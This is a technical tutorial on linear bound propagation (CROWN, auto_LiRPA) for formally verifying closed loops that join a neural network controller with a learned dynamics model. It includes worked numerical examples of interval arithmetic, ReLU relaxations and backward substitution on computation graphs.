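# Linear bound propagation through a neural network controller and a learned dynamics model joined in one computation graph

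## A control loop with a learned plant and what a verifier must bound

A neural network controller takes the measured state of a physical system, called the plant, and returns the next control input, such as a motor torque or a steering angle. When the plant's new state goes back to the controller, the two form a closed loop. For some robots, the model of the plant is also a neural network, trained on recorded motion to predict the next state. Verifying such a loop means computing bounds on its future states that provably hold for every starting state in a given set. One family of programs, named after the 2018 algorithm CROWN, computes these bounds using linear functions of the starting state. The family includes auto_LiRPA, a library that computes the bounds, and alpha-beta-CROWN, a verifier that builds on the library.

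### The loop and its learned plant

Take a robot arm that pushes a block across a table towards a mark. At time step t the state x_t is a list of numbers: the position and angle of the block and the position of the pusher. The controller π computes the control input u_t = π(x_t), here the pusher's next movement. A dynamics network f, meaning a network that predicts the plant's motion, then gives x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t). Substituting the first formula into the second leaves a function of the state alone:

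x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)) = g(x_t)

The function g, called the closed-loop map, takes the current state to the next. It is a single function however many layers the two networks have, so a program that can bound functions can bound g. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for control engineers, starts from the same formula.

A network is useful as the plant model here because the block's motion depends on how its weight presses on the table at each point of contact, which nobody measures. Textbook equations work well for simpler cases, such as a pendulum or an aircraft in calm air. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, give the same general reason for using learned dynamics in robotics, which is that they allow operation in environments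 where analytical modelling is infeasible. One of their tasks is pushing a T-shaped object, in simulation and on a real robot. A guarantee about g is a guarantee about the model, and it carries over to the real block only as far as the model's error allows.

### Why sampled runs are not enough

Running the loop checks one starting state at a time. Each run applies g fifty times and shows whether the block stays on the table, at least in the model. There are uncountably many starting states, so separate runs can't check them all.

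The gaps between tested states can also be large. Suppose the loop misbehaves only when each of six state variables lies in one particular tenth of its range. That region fills a millionth of the volume, so a thousand starting states drawn at random will all miss it with a probability of 99.9 percent. A regular grid does no better in high dimension, because testing ten values for each of a quadrotor's usual twelve state variables takes a trillion runs.

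Testing can still prove that a loop is faulty, because one trajectory that enters a forbidden region is enough. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) used sampled trajectories to cross-check that the loop fails to meet the requirements of four of twelve standard benchmark problems. The search for such a trajectory is called falsification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains that a falsification run that finds no counterexample gives no guarantee, whereas verification aims at a proof that covers all executions. Samples can support a claim about untested states if one adds a bound on how fast the function can change between samples, and the survey describes a method of that kind. The proof then depends on that bound, which must itself be established.

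### The task

The starting states usually form a box B, which sets a lower and an upper limit on each state variable separately. The basic task is to find another box that contains g(B), the set of all next states. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a loop that has one state variable, x, which lies between −1 and 1. The next state is x + 0.1·N(x), where N is a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons each. Their program uses the verifier to compute a lower and an upper limit on that expression.

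For n state variables, the best possible answer is 2n numbers, the minimum and maximum of each component of g over B. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) pose the one-step problem as a set of such optimization problems and note that the controller's nonlinearity makes an exact solution intractable in practice. A verifier instead returns a number provably no greater than each minimum and a number provably no smaller than each maximum.

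An ordinary optimizer that searches for the largest next position returns a value that some actual state attains, so the true maximum is at least that large. A verifier returns an upper bound that the true maximum cannot exceed. Running both is useful because the gap between the two values limits how far off either can be. The same applies to the minimum, with the directions reversed.

To cover several steps, the verifier must bound the reachable set R_t, which contains every state the loop can occupy at step t. R_0 is the set of starting states, and R_{t+1} = g(R_t). The exact sets soon have shapes that no program can store, so the verifier computes an over-approximation of each, a set that contains the true one and may contain extra states. The simplest method repeats the one-step task. If a box contains R_t, and a second box contains every successor of every state in the first, then the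 second box contains R_{t+1}. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) applies the same reasoning to collections of boxes. Each step also propagates the extra states from the previous one, so the boxes can grow.

A bound is sound if it holds for every state in the box. To guarantee this, the computer must also round each lower limit down and each upper limit up, or rounding errors can make the bound unsound. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since the interval from minus infinity to plus infinity is sound for any function. Tightness, which is how closely the bound matches the true range, is harder to achieve. Even the smallest box around the reachable set usually includes states that can't be reached. If g turns a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around the result has twice the area of the square.

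Over-approximation suits safety questions because, as Everett and colleagues explain, if the larger sets avoid all forbidden regions and the last of them lies inside the goal, the same holds for the true sets. But a larger set may overlap a forbidden region only at states outside the true set, so a loose bound can fail to prove a requirement that the loop meets.

This is why alpha-beta-CROWN has three possible results. The user writes the requirement as F(x) > 0 for all x in B. For instance, "the next position stays below 1.5" becomes F(x) = 1.5 − g(x). The result is "verified" if a sound lower bound on F over the whole box is positive. It is "falsified" if the program finds a state in B at which F is zero or negative, which the user can confirm by running the loop. The usual search, as Li and colleagues describe it, starts from many candidate states, moves each in the direction that lowers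 F, and puts it back into the box whenever it leaves. If neither attempt succeeds within the time limit, the result is "unknown". Akinwande and colleagues warn that an inconclusive result does not imply an unsafe system. The loop may be safe but the bounds too loose to show it, or it may be unsafe at a state the search did not find.

### Interval arithmetic and what it forgets

The cheapest way to obtain sound limits is interval arithmetic. It replaces every number in a calculation by an interval and every operation by a rule that returns an interval containing all possible results. The rules for sums and differences are

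[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. The ReLU function, max(0, z), which many networks apply between layers, maps [a, b] to [max(0, a), max(0, b)]. These rules let us propagate a box through both networks of the loop, layer by layer, to bound the next state.

Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, describe this more generally. They define an inclusion function as any function that maps limits on an input to valid limits on the output, and they call it minimal if it always returns the smallest interval that contains the output. Each of the rules above is minimal for its own operation. Chaining them gives an inclusion function for the whole calculation, so the final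 limits are still sound, but this function is not minimal in general.

The simplest example is x − x. For x in [−1, 1], the true result is 0, but interval subtraction gives [−1 − 1, 1 − (−1)] = [−2, 2], which would be correct for x − y if x and y varied independently over [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic treats two occurrences of the same variable as independent because an interval stores only its two limits and no record of where they came from. Numerical analysts call this the dependency problem.

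The computed interval therefore depends on how one writes the function. Jafarpour and colleagues plot the effect for a function of two variables whose first component is (x₁ + x₂)². With both variables in [−1, 1], the sum lies in [−2, 2] and its square in [0, 4], which is exact because each variable occurs only once. Multiplied out, the same component is x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², and the rules give [0, 1] + [−2, 2] + [0, 1] = [−2, 4], which includes negative values even though the component is never negative.

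The error shrinks as the box gets smaller. For such chained rules, Jafarpour and colleagues give a convergence rate of 1, meaning the excess width is at most a constant times the width of the box. For x − x, the excess is twice the width of the box, so halving the box halves the excess.

### Three paths from one state to the next

In a closed loop the same variable occurs several times by construction. Many dynamics networks predict the change in the state, and the model adds that change to the current state. Such a residual next-state model has the form f(x, u) = x + d(x, u), with d the network, and the closed-loop map becomes

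g(x) = x + d(x, π(x))

The current state reaches the next one along three paths: directly, through the addition; through the dynamics network, as its first input; and through the controller, whose output is the dynamics network's second input. A network that predicts the next state outright, without the addition, has only the last two paths. The benchmark loops of Akinwande and colleagues have the same three paths, with equations of motion in place of the dynamics network.

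A loop with one state variable and two linear networks, d(x, u) = 0.2x + u and π(x) = −0.7x, shows what interval arithmetic does to the three paths. Without control, the state would grow by 20% at each step. With the controller, the next state is g(x) = x + 0.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x, so the box [−1, 1] shrinks to [−0.5, 0.5]. In interval arithmetic, the control input lies in [−0.7, 0.7] and the term 0.2x lies in [−0.2, 0.2], so the predicted change lies in [−0.9, 0.9]. Adding the state's own interval gives [−1.9, 1.9]. These limits cannot prove that the next state stays below 1.5, even though it never exceeds 0.5.

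The bound of 1.9 nearly doubles the box, but to reach it the state would have to be 1 on the first two paths and −1 on the path through the controller. The two paths that bypass the controller have coefficients of the same sign, so adding their intervals loses nothing. Their sum, 1.2x, does cover [−1.2, 1.2]. All of the excess comes from the controller's term, which has the opposite sign. A stabilizing controller works by opposing deviations of the state, so a method that doesn't track which state produced which control input loses the effect that makes the loop safe.

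Tighter bounds on the controller network do not fix this if the method keeps only the network's output range. In the example, the range [−0.7, 0.7] is already exact. Manganaris and colleagues trace this approach to early work from 2018, which enclosed the output of a ReLU network in a box and passed the box to a separate tool for the plant. They report that these early methods often had large over-approximation errors. Everett and colleagues object that the calculation applies both extremes of control at every state, which the real controller would hardly ever do. Jafarpour and colleagues say the approach in effect treats the controller as an adversary. The method needs a bound on the control input that still depends on x, so that −0.7x can cancel part of 1.2x.

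Linear bounds are one way to keep that dependence, but older methods can also do so. Satisfiability solvers and mixed-integer programming, which typically encodes each ReLU as a choice between on and off, reason about the constraints of controller and plant together and can be very precise. Li and colleagues note that these methods scale poorly and make little use of graphics processors, and the mixed-integer form also restricts the kinds of network it can handle. Taylor models enclose a function in a polynomial plus an interval for the remainder, which suits smooth, nonlinear dynamics, but Shen and Chou point out that the number of polynomial terms grows combinatorially with the state dimension and the degree. Zonotopes are the images of cubes under linear maps, so they can rotate with the system's motion, unlike axis-aligned boxes. Akinwande and colleagues attribute a leading zonotope tool's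 failures on larger problems to the amount of computation, which grows with the state dimension and the size of the network.

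## 2018: linear bounds by backward substitution through a layered network

For a single network whose layers form a chain, CROWN bounds each output between two linear functions of the input. These bounds hold for every input in the given set. Closed loops, where paths split and merge, require an extension that appeared in 2020.

### The robustness problem

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) introduced CROWN and tested it on image classifiers. A change to the pixels that is too small to notice can make a classifier assign a different label. Ideally, one would compute the largest radius ε around a given image x₀ within which no change alters the label. Finding that radius is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and the exact solver Reluplex could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons. CROWN instead computes a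 smaller radius within which the label is guaranteed to stay the same.

If ε limits the change to each pixel separately, the allowed images form a box, as do the starting states of a control loop. The function to bound is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. If its lower bound over the box is positive, no image in the box gets the rival's label. The program raises ε when this test succeeds, lowers it when the test fails, and repeats until it finds the largest radius it can prove. Zhang and colleagues note that the bound is tighter if the two classes' weights in the last layer are subtracted first and the difference is bounded as one output. Bounding the two scores separately would miss the cancellation of terms they share, as interval arithmetic does with x − x.

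Researchers in program analysis arrived at much the same algorithm. Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented it as DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* in January 2019. For each neuron, DeepPoly stores two numbers that bound its value and two linear expressions that bound it in terms of earlier neurons (*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, 2025). DeepPoly's name for the backward pass, back-substitution, is still in use.

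### Two lines around a ReLU

Substituting one linear function into another gives a linear function, so a network without ReLUs would need no approximation. CROWN therefore encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, which only have to be valid on the range [l, u] of the ReLU's input z. (In this section, u is an upper limit and not the control input.)

| Neuron | Range of z | Lower line | Upper line |
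|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | u ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Active | l ≥ 0 | z | z |
| Unstable | l < 0 < u | αz, with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 | u(z − l)/(u − l) |

Inactive and active neurons are linear over the whole range, so their lines are exact. For an unstable neuron, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph is convex, so it never goes above this line. The lower line is αz, which passes through the origin. Any slope α between 0 and 1 is valid, because αz is then at most z for positive z and at most 0 for negative z.

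Fast-Lin, the method that CROWN improved on, handles only ReLU networks and gives both lines the same slope, u/(u − l). CROWN lets the slopes differ and chooses the lower line's slope α to minimize the area between that line and the ReLU. That area is (1 − α)u²/2 + αl²/2, which is linear in α, so over [0, 1] it is smallest at α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and at α = 0 otherwise.

On a seven-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, trained on CIFAR-10 images, this raised the average guaranteed radius from 0.00134 to 0.00169, a gain of 26 percent. The computation took about 17 seconds per image instead of 9. On a four-layer network for handwritten digits, the gain was 21 percent.

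### The backward step

Suppose the program has shown that the output y satisfies y ≥ a·h + d, where h is the output vector of a ReLU layer, a is a vector of coefficients and d is a constant. The next step expresses this bound in terms of the previous layer.

The ReLU h_i has the input z_i. If its coefficient a_i is positive, the smallest value of a_i h_i occurs where h_i is smallest, so the program replaces h_i by its lower line. If a_i is negative, the smallest value occurs where h_i is largest, and the program uses the upper line. To write this as one formula, let a_i⁺ = max(a_i, 0) and a_i⁻ = min(a_i, 0), and let k_i = u_i/(u_i − l_i) be the slope of the upper line. For unstable neurons,

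a_i h_i ≥ (a_i⁺ α_i + a_i⁻ k_i) z_i − a_i⁻ k_i l_i

The bracket is the new coefficient a′_i, and the last term is added to the constant d. The ReLU inputs are z = Wh′ + b, where h′ is the previous layer's output, W the weight matrix and b the vector of constants. Substituting this gives coefficients a′W on h′ and adds a′·b to d. The program repeats the step until the network's input is the only variable left. For an upper bound on y, it swaps the roles of the two lines.

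Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, work through a small network that is convenient for checking the arithmetic. It has two inputs, x₁ in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 3], and two hidden layers:

z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂, z₂ = −3x₁ + 4x₂, h₁ = ReLU(z₁), h₂ = ReLU(z₂)

s₁ = 4h₁ − 2h₂, s₂ = 2h₁ + h₂, r₁ = ReLU(s₁), r₂ = ReLU(s₂)

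y = −2r₁ + r₂

Interval arithmetic gives z₁ in [−5, 7], z₂ in [−10, 18], s₁ in [−36, 28], s₂ in [0, 32] and y in [−56, 32]. The neuron r₂ is active because s₂ is never negative, and the other three are unstable. Marzari and colleagues set α = 0 throughout.

The lower bound on y starts from the last line. The coefficient of r₁ is negative, so r₁ gives way to its upper line, 28(s₁ + 36)/64 = 0.4375s₁ + 15.75, while r₂ equals s₂ exactly:

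y ≥ −0.875s₁ + s₂ − 31.5

Substituting the definitions of s₁ and s₂ gives

y ≥ −1.5h₁ + 2.75h₂ − 31.5

Now h₁ has a negative coefficient, and its upper line is 7(z₁ + 5)/12. The coefficient of h₂ is positive, and its lower line is 0. This leaves −0.875z₁ − 35.875, or in terms of the inputs

y ≥ −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.875

### The minimum over a box

A linear function takes its minimum over a box at a corner, and the signs of the coefficients determine which one. Each variable with a positive coefficient goes to its lower limit and each variable with a negative coefficient to its upper limit. If B consists of all x with l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i, then

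min over B of (a·x + d) = Σ a_i⁺ l_i + Σ a_i⁻ u_i + d

Both coefficients in the example are negative, so the minimum is at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3, where the bound equals −3.5 − 2.625 − 35.875 = −42. The corresponding calculation for the upper bound gives 24.3. Marzari and colleagues used mixed-integer programming to find the true range, which runs from −33 to about 18.9. Linear bounds removed about 60 percent of the excess width left by interval arithmetic.

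For a box with centre x₀ and half-width ε in every direction, the minimum of a·x + d is a·x₀ + d − ε Σ|a_i|. Similar formulas hold when the input set is a ball in another norm. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) still applies the same back-substitution and closed formula to networks that encode data for transmission over noisy channels. Zhang and colleagues also tried quadratic bounds on the activation functions, which required searching for the minimum by gradient descent.

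The example also shows a weakness in the area rule for α. The input of h₂ ranges from −10 to 18, so the rule sets α = 1 and replaces h₂ with z₂ instead of 0. With everything else unchanged, the lower bound becomes −10x₁ + 10.125x₂ − 35.875. Its minimum is −66, which is worse than the −56 from interval arithmetic. The rule minimizes the area at one ReLU, regardless of how that ReLU affects the output. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020), which introduced auto_LiRPA, points out that α = 0 gives a relaxation provably tighter than the interval one. Later verifiers choose α by optimization.

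### Where the intermediate bounds come from

The lines around a ReLU depend on l and u, so the program must bound the input of every hidden neuron before it can bound the output. These intermediate bounds have a large effect on the result. At z = 0, where the ReLU is 0, the upper line has height −ul/(u − l), which is 1 for the range [−2, 2] and 0.5 for [−1, 1]. If a better calculation narrows a neuron's range from [−0.1, 3] to [0.05, 3], the neuron is always active and its error disappears.

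Interval arithmetic, as in the example, is the way to get intermediate bounds with the least computation. It computes two numbers per neuron where ordinary evaluation computes one, so it takes time of the same order as running the network, which we call r. A single backward pass from the outputs then takes about r for each output. Xu and colleagues recommend combining the two for training, where a program must recompute the bounds many thousands of times.

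The original form of CROWN is more thorough. It treats each hidden neuron's input as the network's output and runs a backward pass from there to the input box. It works layer by layer from the first hidden layer, because each pass uses the limits of all earlier layers. Li and colleagues describe this recursion as the simplest and tightest way to obtain the limits. If N neurons need bounds, the total computation is of order N·r. For m layers of n neurons, N is about mn and r about mn², which gives the m²n³ that Zhang and colleagues state.

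In a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and ten outputs, the full method thus requires about 3,000 backward passes for the lower limits and as many for the upper limits, while the faster method requires ten for each. Passes from early layers are short, and a program can run all the passes from one layer together as a matrix multiplication. Zhang and colleagues needed about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons. Even so, *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) identifies back-substitution as the main bottleneck of DeepPoly's analysis and moves it to graphics processors.

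An experiment by Marzari and colleagues suggests how much loose intermediate bounds reduce precision. They replaced the guaranteed ranges of hidden neurons with the smallest and largest values seen in random samples, and could then certify radii up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case methods. But a sampled range can be too narrow, so the resulting bound holds only with a stated confidence, at least 99 percent in their tests, and some inputs may violate it.

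### Sine, tanh and products

A closed loop usually contains operations other than ReLU. Many controllers end in a tanh function, which keeps the command within the motor's limits. A robot model may have to rotate a predicted movement from the robot's frame of reference into the room's, which requires sines, cosines and products. The backward step works for all of these operations once each has linear functions that bound it from below and above.

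Tanh is convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones. Where a curve is concave, the secant (the line joining its endpoints) lies below it and every tangent lies above it. So on a range with l ≥ 0, the secant is the lower line and a tangent is the upper line. On [0, 1], for example, the secant is 0.762z and the tangent at the midpoint is 0.786z + 0.069. These lines are never more than 0.1 apart, while the interval of possible values, [0, 0.762], has a width of 0.762. On a range with u ≤ 0, a tangent is the lower line and the secant is the upper line.

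If the range includes both signs, Zhang and colleagues draw the upper line from the left endpoint so that it is tangent to the curve at d ≥ 0. They find d by binary search, and if it exceeds u, they use the secant instead. They draw the lower line the same way, from the right endpoint to a tangent point at or below zero. In their tests, certifying a tanh network took 18 to 40 percent longer than certifying a ReLU network of the same size.

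Sine is also convex from −π to 0 and concave from 0 to π. Li and colleagues apply the same secant and tangent rules there, with tangents on both sides when the range includes both negative and positive values. They derive the lines for other ranges similarly.

For a product xy, with x in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y], the linear bounds are the McCormick inequalities. They follow from the fact that x − l_x and y − l_y are both non-negative, so that their product is too. Multiplying out (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 gives the first line below, and the other three combinations of limits give the rest:

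xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y

xy ≥ u_y x + u_x y − u_x u_y

xy ≤ l_y x + u_x y − u_x l_y

xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y

The backward step needs one lower and one upper function, so a program picks one of each pair or a weighted average of the two. The error of the first inequality is exactly (x − l_x)(y − l_y), which is at most the product of the two widths, so halving both ranges reduces the largest error to a quarter. The bound can be loose on wide ranges. If x and y both lie in [−1, 1], the first inequality becomes xy ≥ −x − y − 1, and its right-hand side is −3 at x = y = 1, although xy is never below −1. Weighting the two lower bounds equally gives the constant −1, the same lower bound that interval arithmetic gives.

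### Backward and forward propagation

Forward propagation instead computes linear bounds from input to output. For each neuron, it stores a lower and an upper linear function of the network's input, then uses these functions to compute the next layer's. Its bounds are usually looser than those from backward propagation because it chooses the lines for a neuron before combining the paths from that neuron to the output.

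In the example, h₁ enters both s₁ and s₂. The lower bound on y requires an upper function for s₁, which uses the upper line of h₁, and a lower function for s₂, which uses the lower line of h₁. Forward propagation therefore replaces h₁ with 7(z₁ + 5)/12 in s₁ and with 0 in s₂, though a neuron has only one value at a time. The resulting lower bound is −56, no better than interval arithmetic. The backward pass reached −42 because it first added the two coefficients of h₁, −3.5 + 2 = −1.5, and so needed only the upper line.

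Xu and colleagues compared the two directions on a Transformer trained, without regard to verification, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They allowed one word in each sentence to change to a synonym. Interval arithmetic verified the correct answer for 0.6 percent of the test sentences, and forward propagation for 60.6 percent. Adding a backward pass from the output raised this to 65.0 percent. On an LSTM, an older type of language network, that had no special training, neither linear method verified any sentences.

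Forward propagation is attractive for control because its computation grows with the number of inputs, which is often small in control problems. Each neuron's lower and upper linear bounds need one coefficient per input, so each bound has six coefficients for a plant with six state variables, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. One forward pass bounds all hidden neurons, and a backward pass can then use those bounds to bound the next state.

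## 2020: general computation graphs, skip connections and residual next-state models

CROWN, as Zhang and colleagues published it, processes a list of layers from last to first. A closed loop with a residual next-state model doesn't fit this format, because the state feeds into the controller, the dynamics network and the final addition. The edge from the state to the addition is a skip connection, which carries a value past intermediate operations. In 2020, Xu and colleagues extended the backward pass to general computation graphs like this one and released the program as auto_LiRPA.

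The program represents a function as a computation graph. Each node is an elementary operation, such as an addition, a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, and each edge carries a result to an operation that uses it. The graph must be acyclic, meaning that no path returns to its starting node. Feedback control meets this requirement because the control input changes the state only at the next time step, so the graph of one step runs from x_t to a separate node, x_{t+1}.

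Some earlier programs could bound networks with skip connections. Xu and colleagues list two that handled residual image classifiers and two that handled general graphs, one of which used only interval arithmetic. None of the four could work directly from a model's existing source code. Separate papers had extended CROWN to recurrent networks and to Transformers. Xu and colleagues compare this to the time before automatic differentiation, when researchers had to program each new network's gradient themselves. With auto_LiRPA, the user writes only the forward computation, and the library derives the bounds from its graph. Xu and colleagues tested the library on image and text classifiers, and they mention plant control only as a possible application.

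### The backward pass on a graph

Let h_i be the value at node i and h_o the output. The program keeps a coefficient matrix A_i for every node and one vector of constants c. At every stage of the pass, these satisfy

h_o ≥ Σ A_i h_i + c

for all inputs in the given set. A_i has one row per output and one column per entry of h_i, so bounding six state variables in terms of a layer of 64 neurons takes a 6 × 64 matrix. A second set of matrices serves the upper bound.

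At the start, A_o is the identity matrix and everything else is zero, so the inequality is just h_o ≥ h_o. Each step then eliminates one node. Suppose the operation at node i has the linear relaxation

Σ L_j h_j + b ≤ h_i ≤ Σ U_j h_j + b′

where j runs over the node's inputs. With A_i⁺ for the positive entries of A_i and A_i⁻ for the negative ones, the program makes three updates:

A_j ← A_j + A_i⁺ L_j + A_i⁻ U_j, for each input j

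c ← c + A_i⁺ b + A_i⁻ b′

A_i ← 0

For a ReLU, this is the 2018 backward step, except that the program adds the new coefficient to A_j instead of overwriting it. In a chain of layers, both give the same result because A_j is zero before the update. In a general graph, A_j may already hold a coefficient from another path, which overwriting would erase.

The program must also eliminate a node's successors before the node itself. Before the pass, it counts each node's successors, leaving out any that do not affect the output. Each update to A_j lowers node j's count by one, and when the count reaches zero, node j joins the queue for elimination. Input nodes never join the queue, so when it is empty, only they still have coefficients, and the output has a linear lower bound in terms of the inputs.

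Xu and colleagues prove by induction that this procedure eliminates every operation exactly once and that the result is sound. Each step replaces one term of a valid lower bound with something no larger, so the bound stays valid.

Waiting for all successors also makes the bound tighter, because the program adds up a neuron's coefficients before it chooses a line, as it did for h₁ in the network of Marzari and colleagues. Eliminating a node once for each successor would take far longer on deep graphs. A residual loop has three paths after one time step, nine after two and 59,049 after ten, although the ten-step graph has only about ten times as many nodes as the one-step graph.

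Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training, also moves from the output to the inputs and adds contributions where paths meet. If every operation in the graph is linear, the bound's coefficients equal the gradient. At a nonlinear operation, backpropagation uses the slope at a single point, while a bound needs lines that are valid over a whole range. As in a layered network, the program can find this range with a backward pass that starts at the operation's input. For a neuron in the dynamics network, that pass continues through the controller, so the neuron's range reflects what the controller does at each state.

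A graph can have several inputs, each with its own set of allowed values. Xu and colleagues used this to bound a classifier's loss over a range of network weights instead of a range of images. For control, Li and colleagues add a second input beside the state, a disturbance that has its own box of allowed values.

### Addition, concatenation and slicing

A dynamics network usually takes the state and the control input as one list. Concatenation forms this list by writing the entries of u after those of x. Slicing is the reverse: it picks some entries out of a longer list, such as the position out of a state that also contains the speed. For these operations and for addition, the program passes back the coefficient matrix A of the result as follows:

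| Operation | Coefficients passed back |
|---|---|
| s = a + b | A to a and A to b |
| s = a − b | A to a and −A to b |
| s = k·a, with k a fixed number | kA to a |
| z = (x, u), with n entries in x and m in u | the first n columns of A to x, the last m to u |
| s = the first k entries of a | A to those entries, zeros to the others |

Suppose x has two entries, u has one, and the coefficients on z are (3, −1, 2). The program passes (3, −1) to x and 2 to u. This split is exact because grouping the terms of 3x₁ − x₂ + 2u differently doesn't change their sum.

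All five rules follow from the fact that each operation is affine, meaning that its result is a sum of matrices times the inputs plus a constant: h_i = Σ M_j h_j + b. Addition uses identity matrices, while concatenation and slicing use matrices of zeros and ones. An affine operation is its own lower and upper bound, so L_j and U_j both equal M_j, and the update A_i⁺M_j + A_i⁻M_j is A_i M_j. The step therefore replaces h_i with an equal expression rather than a bound.

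After concatenation, interval arithmetic would store only a box containing the pairs (x, u). The backward pass instead stores separate coefficients for x and u, so when it reaches the controller, it can replace u with a bound that depends on x.

In the joint graph, state and control terms can begin to cancel in the first layer of the dynamics network. This layer computes W_x x + W_u u + b, where W_x and W_u are the weight matrix columns for the state x and the control input u. For a neuron that receives x + u, with u = −0.7x and x in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives the range [−1.7, 1.7], while the joint graph gives [−0.3, 0.3].

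### The total coefficient of the state

Take the residual loop again, with x′ for the next state: x′ = x + d(x, π(x)). Let v be a row of weights that selects what to bound, such as (1, 0) for the first of two state variables. The final addition passes v to both of its inputs:

v·x′ = v·x + v·d(x, u)

Eliminating the layers of the dynamics network gives a bound with one row of coefficients for the state and another for the control input:

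v·d(x, u) ≥ P·x + Q·u + c₁

The program then eliminates the layers of the controller, starting from Q:

Q·π(x) ≥ K·x + c₂

Substituting both bounds into the first line gives

v·x′ ≥ (v + P + K)·x + c₁ + c₂

The state's total coefficient is the sum of the coefficients along its three paths. In the loop with d(x, u) = 0.2x + u and π(x) = −0.7x, these are 1, 0.2 and −0.7, which sum to 0.5. The program therefore computes the true range [−0.5, 0.5], whereas interval arithmetic gave [−1.9, 1.9].

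How much this helps depends on the signs of v_i, P_i and K_i. Over a box with half-width ε_i for each state variable, the minimum of the linear lower bound is Σ ε_i |v_i + P_i + K_i| below its value at the centre. If a method bounds the three paths separately and adds the results, the drop is Σ ε_i (|v_i| + |P_i| + |K_i|). The two drops are equal when the three terms for each variable have the same sign. The first is smaller whenever a stabilizing controller makes K_i negative while v_i + P_i is positive. In a nonlinear network, P and K also depend on the line that the program chooses at each ReLU, and a poor choice can undo the benefit.

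### A worked example with two ReLUs

A small loop makes this visible. The state x is a single number between −1 and 1. The controller pushes back only when the state is positive, and the dynamics network has one neuron:

u = −ReLU(x)

x′ = x − 0.5·ReLU(x + u + 1)

For negative x, the control input u is 0 and the next state is 0.5x − 0.5, which runs from −1 to −0.5. For x ≥ 0, u cancels x inside the second ReLU, which then returns 1, so the next state is x − 0.5, which runs from −0.5 to 0.5. The true range is therefore [−1, 0.5].

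Interval arithmetic puts u in [−1, 0] and the plant neuron's input, p = x + u + 1, in [−1, 2]. The neuron's output r lies in [0, 2], and the next state in [−2, 1].

A better method keeps the box for u but bounds the plant linearly in x and u. The plant neuron is unstable on [−1, 2], and its upper line is r ≤ 2(p + 1)/3. This gives

x′ ≥ x − (x + u + 2)/3 = (2/3)x − u/3 − 2/3

The minimum over the box is −4/3, at x = −1 and u = 0. For the upper bound, the program uses the plant neuron's lower line with slope 1 and obtains x′ ≤ 0.5x − 0.5u − 0.5, which is at most 0.5. Boxing the control input first thus gives the interval [−4/3, 0.5] for x′.

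On the joint graph, the program starts with the range of p. Let h = ReLU(x), so that u = −h and p = x − h + 1. The coefficient of h is negative, and the upper line of this ReLU on [−1, 1] is (x + 1)/2. Therefore

p ≥ x − (x + 1)/2 + 1 = 0.5x + 0.5 ≥ 0

The plant neuron is always active. Interval arithmetic missed this because it combined x = −1 with u = −1, although the controller returns 0 at that state. The program can now replace r with p exactly, and only the controller's ReLU still needs a relaxation. With its lower slope fixed at 1, the backward pass for the lower bound goes as follows:

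| Node eliminated | Replacement | Lower bound on x′ |
|---|---|---|
| x′ | x − 0.5r | x − 0.5r |
| r | p | x − 0.5p |
| p | x + u + 1 | 0.5x − 0.5u − 0.5 |
| u | −h | 0.5x + 0.5h − 0.5 |
| h | x, its lower line | x − 0.5 |

The minimum of x − 0.5 is −1.5. The upper bound differs only in the last row, where the upper line (x + 1)/2 gives 0.75x − 0.25, which is at most 0.5. The joint graph therefore gives [−1.5, 0.5]. Its lower limit is looser than the −4/3 from boxing the control input.

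The error comes from the line h ≥ x. At x = −1 it allows h = −1, which a ReLU never outputs, and therefore a control input of 1 where the real controller applies 0. The box for u is crude, but it excludes positive control inputs. Using the slope-0 line h ≥ 0 instead would give a joint lower limit of −1, the true minimum. Splitting the range at x = 0 would also remove the error, because the ReLU is linear on each half.

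Joining the graphs keeps the dependence between state and control input, but this alone does not guarantee a tighter bound. As a function of the state, the joint bound is exact for every x ≥ 0, while the bound from the boxed control input is (2/3)x − 2/3 at its worst u. The joint bound is tighter for all x above −0.5, which is most of the range, and looser only near x = −1, where the minimum lies. Since both bounds are sound, a program can compute both and keep the higher minimum, −4/3.

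The auto_LiRPA library offers a fixed slope of 1 as an option, listed as "one-lb" in its *Bound Options*. The default is CROWN's area rule, which gives a tie such as [−1, 1] slope 0 in the version that Xu and colleagues give. The problem can also occur with the default. For starting states in [−1, 1.1], the default slope is 1, and the joint lower limit is again −1.5, compared with about −1.36 for the boxed control input and a true minimum of −1.

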